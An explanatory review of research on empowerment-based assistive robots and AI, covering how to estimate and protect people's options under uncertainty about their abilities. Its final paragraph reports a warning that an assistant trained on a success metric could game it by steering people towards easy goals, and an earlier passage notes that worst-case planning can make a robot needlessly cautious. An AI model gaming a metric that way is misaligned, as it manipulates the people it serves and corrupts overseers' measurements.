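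Immediate choice is high both when someone could do many things next and when they have no idea what to do. Reddy and colleagues, in their work on interfaces, took erratic commands as a sign of confusion, but the same behaviour raises the immediate choice score.

Even so, immediate choice worked surprisingly well in two games. In one, two agents can collect an apple only by standing on different sides of it. With a cooperative partner, the leader's average immediate choice was 55% of its maximum and its rewards were 94% of theirs. With a partner that acted at random, the figures were 19% and 4%. A helper trained only to raise the leader's immediate choice became about as useful as one trained on the leader's own rewards. In the other, a game of tag, three such helpers protected the leader better than helpers trained on its rewards. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because the leader's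 rewards change only when it gets caught, whereas immediate choice gives feedback at every step.

In both games, however, the researchers calculated the score directly from the leader's policy, so that they could test the idea separately from estimating the score through observation. An assistant helping a person would have to estimate the score from observation, and it would have the least data about the situations that the person tends to avoid.

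### Letting a language model stand in for the person

Someone typing at a keyboard can produce almost any text, so working out which actions are possible is less of a problem. The assistant needs to know which parts of the text involve a decision. Ellis and colleagues estimate this from how well a language model predicts the text, since easily predicted words can't carry much information about what comes after them. The text's unpredictability to the model is a rough estimate of an upper limit on the writer's effective empowerment.

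They tested the idea on 18 people who were solving programming problems. Each person worked alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant had the new training, and the other was the same model without it, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens (words or fragments of words). Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

| | Trained assistant | Untrained assistant |
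|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using more | 78% | 22% |
| Gave more relevant suggestions | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in enjoyment, acceptance and deletion were statistically significant, but the difference in relevance was not. Multiplying the averages suggests that people accepted about 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the other, so the trained assistant probably pleased people mostly by interrupting them less. We can't tell from the study whether it also stopped in better places, because the two assistants differed in how much they wrote. In the simulated tests, Ellis and colleagues included other assistants with shorter suggestions, and more problems were still solved with the trained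 assistant.

The method assumes that text the language model can easily predict is also obvious to the person. In these experiments, another language model, rather than a person, wrote the training text as attempts at 4,138 programming problems. The method also can't distinguish decisions from slips. If the training text came from someone whose tremor made them hit neighbouring keys, the model would predict the slips poorly, and the assistant would learn to leave those moments to the typist as if they were important choices.

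### Scoring goals with a model of habits and mistakes

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, take the opposite approach and make the designer write down how people fall short. In their model, a person with goal $g$ acts according to

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\nu\,\pi^0(a\mid s,g)+(1-\nu)\,\pi^{\beta}(a\mid s,g)$$

where $\pi^0$ is habit, $\pi^\beta$ is a deliberate choice that gets more reliable as $\beta$ rises, and $\nu$ is how often habit takes over. The robot uses this to calculate $C_g$, the probability that the person would attain goal $g$ if they wanted it. It does so for every goal they might have. Their power is then

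$$I=\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

With $\zeta$ above 1, goals a person can reliably attain count for more. At Heitzig and Potham's preferred value of 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, while someone who can attain any of four goals half the time has 0 bits.

The power of a person who nearly always takes the left-hand door depends on why they take it. If they prefer what is on the left, they could still go right whenever they wanted, so they can reach either room with probability 1 and have 1 bit of power. But suppose they want the two rooms equally often and take the left-hand door out of habit 98% of the time, whichever room they want. They would still go left on 99% of trips, but they would have only a 2% chance of reaching the right-hand room when they wanted it, so their power would be almost zero. Both explanations produce the same proportion of trips to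 the left, so the robot can't tell from a count of trips which one is true.

The best help also depends on how empowerment is measured, even when the model of the person's body is written down and stays the same. For the person with the 30% slips, cutting the slips to 10% raises channel capacity by 0.73 bits, while opening four more directions raises it by 0.63 bits. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure at $\zeta=2$, cutting the slips also gains 0.73 bits, but the new directions gain 1 bit if the person makes no extra mistakes when choosing among eight. At $\zeta=3$, cutting the slips is better again.

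A clear advantage of modelling mistakes is that the robot then has a reason to check commands. Heitzig and Potham analyse this in their 2026 paper. A person wants the robot to do A or B, but each command or confirmation goes wrong with a fixed probability. The robot waits for several matching answers in a row and starts again if they don't match. Every answer takes time, which the formula discounts by 1%. It gives these discounted chances that the person gets what they want:

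| Mistakes per answer | One answer | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 30% | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

If the person makes mistakes 10% of the time, the robot should ask for confirmation once, because two answers are slightly better than three before rounding. If the rate is 30%, it should ask twice. In this example, a rough model of the person's limits is much better than none. When the true rate is 30%, a robot that assumes 10% loses 0.04, while one that assumes no mistakes obeys the first command and loses 0.16.

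To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where a higher $\xi$ gives more protection to those with the least power. At $\xi=1$, a robot can't justify taking away one person's last bit by giving any amount of extra power to one other person who also has a bit. In the building with the ramp and the staircase, if the robot knows what everyone can do, this rule keeps the ramp clear for the wheelchair user until there are 15 walkers. Doubling the wheelchair user's weight stops working at 13. Setting $\xi$ to 2 keeps it clear with up to 41.

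The 2025 paper reports a small experiment on a grid, where a locked door separates a person from their goal and only the robot can open it. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. Like Du and colleagues' grid experiment, this one doesn't test what happens when the robot is wrong about the person's abilities.

### Averaging over what a person might be able to do

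Whatever method a designer uses, some uncertainty about the person will remain. The robot can represent it as a set of possible models of the person, each with a probability. Two obvious ways to get a single empowerment estimate from these are to average the models into one and calculate its empowerment, or to calculate the empowerment under each model and average the results.

These give different answers. Let $w_\theta$ be the probability of person $\theta$, $p_\theta$ the forward model for that person, and $C$ the channel capacity. Then

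$$C\Big(\sum_\theta w_\theta\,p_\theta\Big)\;\le\;\sum_\theta w_\theta\,C(p_\theta)$$

For any fixed way of choosing actions, the actions carry no more information under the blended model than they do on average under the separate models. This includes the way of choosing that is best for the blended model. Under each separate model, actions chosen in the way that is best for that model carry at least as much information as actions chosen in the way that is best for the blend.

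In the simplest case, a person has a left and a right button, and the robot thinks the buttons are as likely to be swapped as not. In the blended model, each button leads to each result half the time, so the person has 0 bits of empowerment. They have 1 bit in each separate model, so the average is 1 bit.

Usually the gap is smaller. Say there are 4 places on the ground floor and 12 upstairs, and the robot gives a person a 50% chance of being able to climb the stairs. If they can't, an attempt leaves them at the bottom of the stairs. Averaging the capacities for the two cases gives 3 bits, while blending the cases before computing capacity gives 2.69. The gap is smaller here because a failed climb ends in a different place from a successful one.

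For people who know their own bodies, the average of the separate capacities makes more sense. Someone who can't climb stairs knows this and plans around it. Only the robot is unsure, and its uncertainty doesn't reduce what the person can do. Blending would also credit the robot for merely learning about the person. When it found out which button did what, its estimate would jump from 0 bits to 1, although the person would be no better off.

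Blending is closer to the truth when the person is as unsure of their abilities as the robot is. This might be someone in their first week after a stroke, or someone with a new wheelchair whose controls they haven't tried. Even then, blending underestimates their empowerment over a long horizon, because they would learn from their first few attempts.

### When to plan for the worst case

A robot that uses the average of separate capacities can act sensibly without recognising a heart condition. Suppose a person it knows nothing about is in the building from the previous section, with a gallery that only the stairs lead to. If the cart blocks the stairs, the person has 4 bits of empowerment whether or not they can climb. If it blocks the ramp, they have 4.32 bits if they can climb and 2 if they can't. Blocking the ramp gives a higher average only if the robot is more than 86% sure that they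 can climb.

Averaging over what one stranger might be able to do leads to the same decision as adding up a crowd with those proportions, so it has the same problem with minorities. If 90% of passers-by can climb stairs and the robot can't tell who can't, it will block the ramp every time, and the same 10% of people will always lose 2 bits. A robot that uses a worst-case estimate compares the lowest figure for each choice, 2 bits with the ramp blocked and 4 with it clear, and keeps the ramp clear.

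It matters which quantity the robot takes the worst case of. Assuming that everyone has the fewest abilities they might have is not safe, because the robot then counts no loss when it parks at the foot of the steps that someone climbs with the help of a rail. For a penalty on lost options, the robot should look for the greatest possible loss instead:

$$\max_\theta\,\big[\mathcal{E}_\theta(\text{before})-\mathcal{E}_\theta(\text{after})\big]$$

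This includes the version of the person who can use the steps, so the robot calculates a loss of one bit and parks elsewhere.

Planning for the greatest loss can make a robot too cautious. If the robot considers enough possible people, almost anything it does would hurt one of them, so it would take long detours or stand still. Worst-case planning makes most sense when the robot has a reasonable alternative and a mistake would either be hard to undo or always harm the same people.

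The case for caution is weaker when the robot is helping instead of avoiding harm. In the two-door example, opening the narrow door A would raise the person's empowerment from 2 bits to 3.58 if they fit through it, and opening the wide door B would certainly raise it to 2.58. A robot following the worst-case rule opens B. One that maximises average empowerment opens A if the chance that the person fits is above 37%. If the robot can watch what happens and open B a minute later, it loses very little by trying A first.

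### What research on inferring goals adds

The robot can estimate the chance that someone fits through door A from whether they use it, but the estimate depends on what it assumes about their wishes. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% chance that the person fits, opens the door, and sees nobody go through for ten days. If it assumes that a person who fits would use the door on 10% of days, the chance falls to 26%. If it assumes they would use it on only 1% of days, the chance falls to 47%.

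Wrong assumptions about a person's options can also distort estimates of what they want. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheap one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that they like flashy packaging. Similarly, a robot that assumes a wheelchair user can climb stairs could conclude that they prefer long ramps.

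Freedman and colleagues simulated this on four small grids. A person chose the best route available to them, and the robot inferred the person's preferences while assuming that a different set of routes was available. The table gives the average reward the robot lost because of the wrong assumption.

| Routes the robot assumes | Is the best route really open to the person? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
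| Some missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Some extra | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | 0.00 |
| Some extra | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

In the last case, the person's choice can be the worst of all the routes the robot considers, and the robot then learns the opposite of the truth. A repertoire copied from the assistant's own body is likely to cause this kind of error because it typically adds some abilities and leaves out others.

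Freedman and colleagues' suggestion that designers lean towards a large set of choices doesn't carry over to empowerment. When a robot infers goals, an extra choice matters only as something the person turned down, but in an empowerment estimate, an extra choice that leads somewhere new adds directly to the total. This is why the narrow door scored higher than the wide one.

Another of their points does carry over. If a person does something outside the robot's set of possible actions, the robot can detect at once that the set is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that it then fall back on some safe behaviour. This check only reveals abilities that the robot left out, and one that it wrongly included can go unnoticed indefinitely because people don't do everything they can.

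More broadly, any model of a person is likely to be slightly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that, with continuous actions, a tiny error in the model of how someone acts can produce an enormous error in their inferred goals. However, the proof assumes that the person's behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the robot happened to observe. They also prove that if behaviour changes smoothly with goals, in a sense they define, the expected squared error in the inferred goals is at most proportional to the error in the model.

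The researchers also had ten people play Lunar Lander with the landing pad in different places. The players tended to allow too little for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The model's estimate of where the players were trying to land got steadily better as the researchers changed it from a near-perfect pilot to an imitation of these players.

If the robot is choosing between two kinds of help and every empowerment estimate is within $\varepsilon$ bits of the truth, its choice can't be more than $2\varepsilon$ bits worse than the best one. Small errors therefore reduce the benefit only slightly, but errors about abilities are often large, such as the 1.58 bits for the narrow door.

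For the encouraging result, Hong and colleagues weight the model's error in each state by how often the person is in that state. A model can therefore score very well while being completely wrong about places the person never goes, such as the corridor to the fire exit. Such errors matter little when inferring everyday goals, but an estimate of someone's options has to cover those places too.

Knowing what kind of limit someone has seems to matter more than how severe it is. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared robots that knew how a simulated person deviated from rational choice with robots that assumed ordinary random mistakes. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the deviations themselves. The same is plausible for bodies, since someone who always veers clockwise has almost twice the empowerment of someone who slips as often in random directions. According to Hong and colleagues,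 Reddy, Dragan and Levine found in 2018 that learning a person's mistaken beliefs about how the world works makes inferences about their goals more accurate. An assistant could use such beliefs to predict which options the person will fail to use despite being physically able to.

No known study has repeated these experiments with empowerment in place of goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a model refined through interaction, with a known limit on its error, would extend their guarantees from the modelled human to the real one, but they don't supply such a model.

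### Checks on the person

A designer can start without involving the person, by recalculating the robot's ranking of its choices with and without each ability in doubt. Whether the person fits through door A changes the ranking. Their ability to switch on the lamp doesn't affect it, so the designer doesn't need to check that ability.

The easiest way to check an ability that matters is to ask the person. Freedman and colleagues propose that robots verify their assumptions about a person's choices with that person. If there is a 50% chance that someone fits through door A, opening A without asking gives them 2.79 bits of empowerment on average. Asking first gives 3.08, because the robot can then open whichever door is better for them. Asking therefore adds 0.29 bits, and it could add at most 0.37, when both doors are equally good on average. If the annoyance of being asked outweighs the gain,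 the robot should pick a door without asking.

People aren't always right when asked what they can do. In Warren's experiments, people judged accurately which steps they could climb, but Hong and colleagues cite research in which people overestimated their control over chance events. Someone with a new impairment may not yet know what they can do, and others may not want to discuss their abilities with a machine.

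Testing the ability gives better evidence but takes many trials. If someone manages a transfer from bed to chair ten times in a row, their true success rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is at least 95% takes 59 successes in a row. The trials should also cover the conditions that matter, such as the evening, when the person is tired. For people who use an interface, Gopinath and colleagues' pair of tests is a good model because it distinguishes not knowing the right signal from being unable to produce it.

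After that, the assistant can keep comparing its predictions with what happens. If its model gives someone a 95% chance of opening a door and they manage it on only 14 of 20 attempts, the model is almost certainly wrong, because a result that bad would occur only about once in 3,000 times if the model were right. This check can reveal that a door is too heavy, but not if the person has stopped trying to open it. The designer should therefore also list the options that affect the ranking and that nobody has seen the person try, and ask about those.

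Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a related check on whether people get what they want. It needs two figures from the assistant's logs: how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing, $p$, and how often they would achieve it by chance, $q$. As long as $p$ is above $q$, the gap between them gives a minimum for how much information the outcomes carry about people's goals:

$$p\log_2\frac{1}{q}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-q}-H(p)$$

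where $H(p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an attempt succeeds. With four equally likely goals and a 90% success rate, the formula gives the same 1.37 bits as the earlier guessing argument, but it also covers goals that overlap. It would expose crossed wires, which an estimate of empowerment can't. The logs have to show what each person was trying to do, which may mean asking them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against training the assistant to raise this figure, because that would corrupt the measurement. An assistant could raise the figure by steering people towards goals that are easy to achieve.
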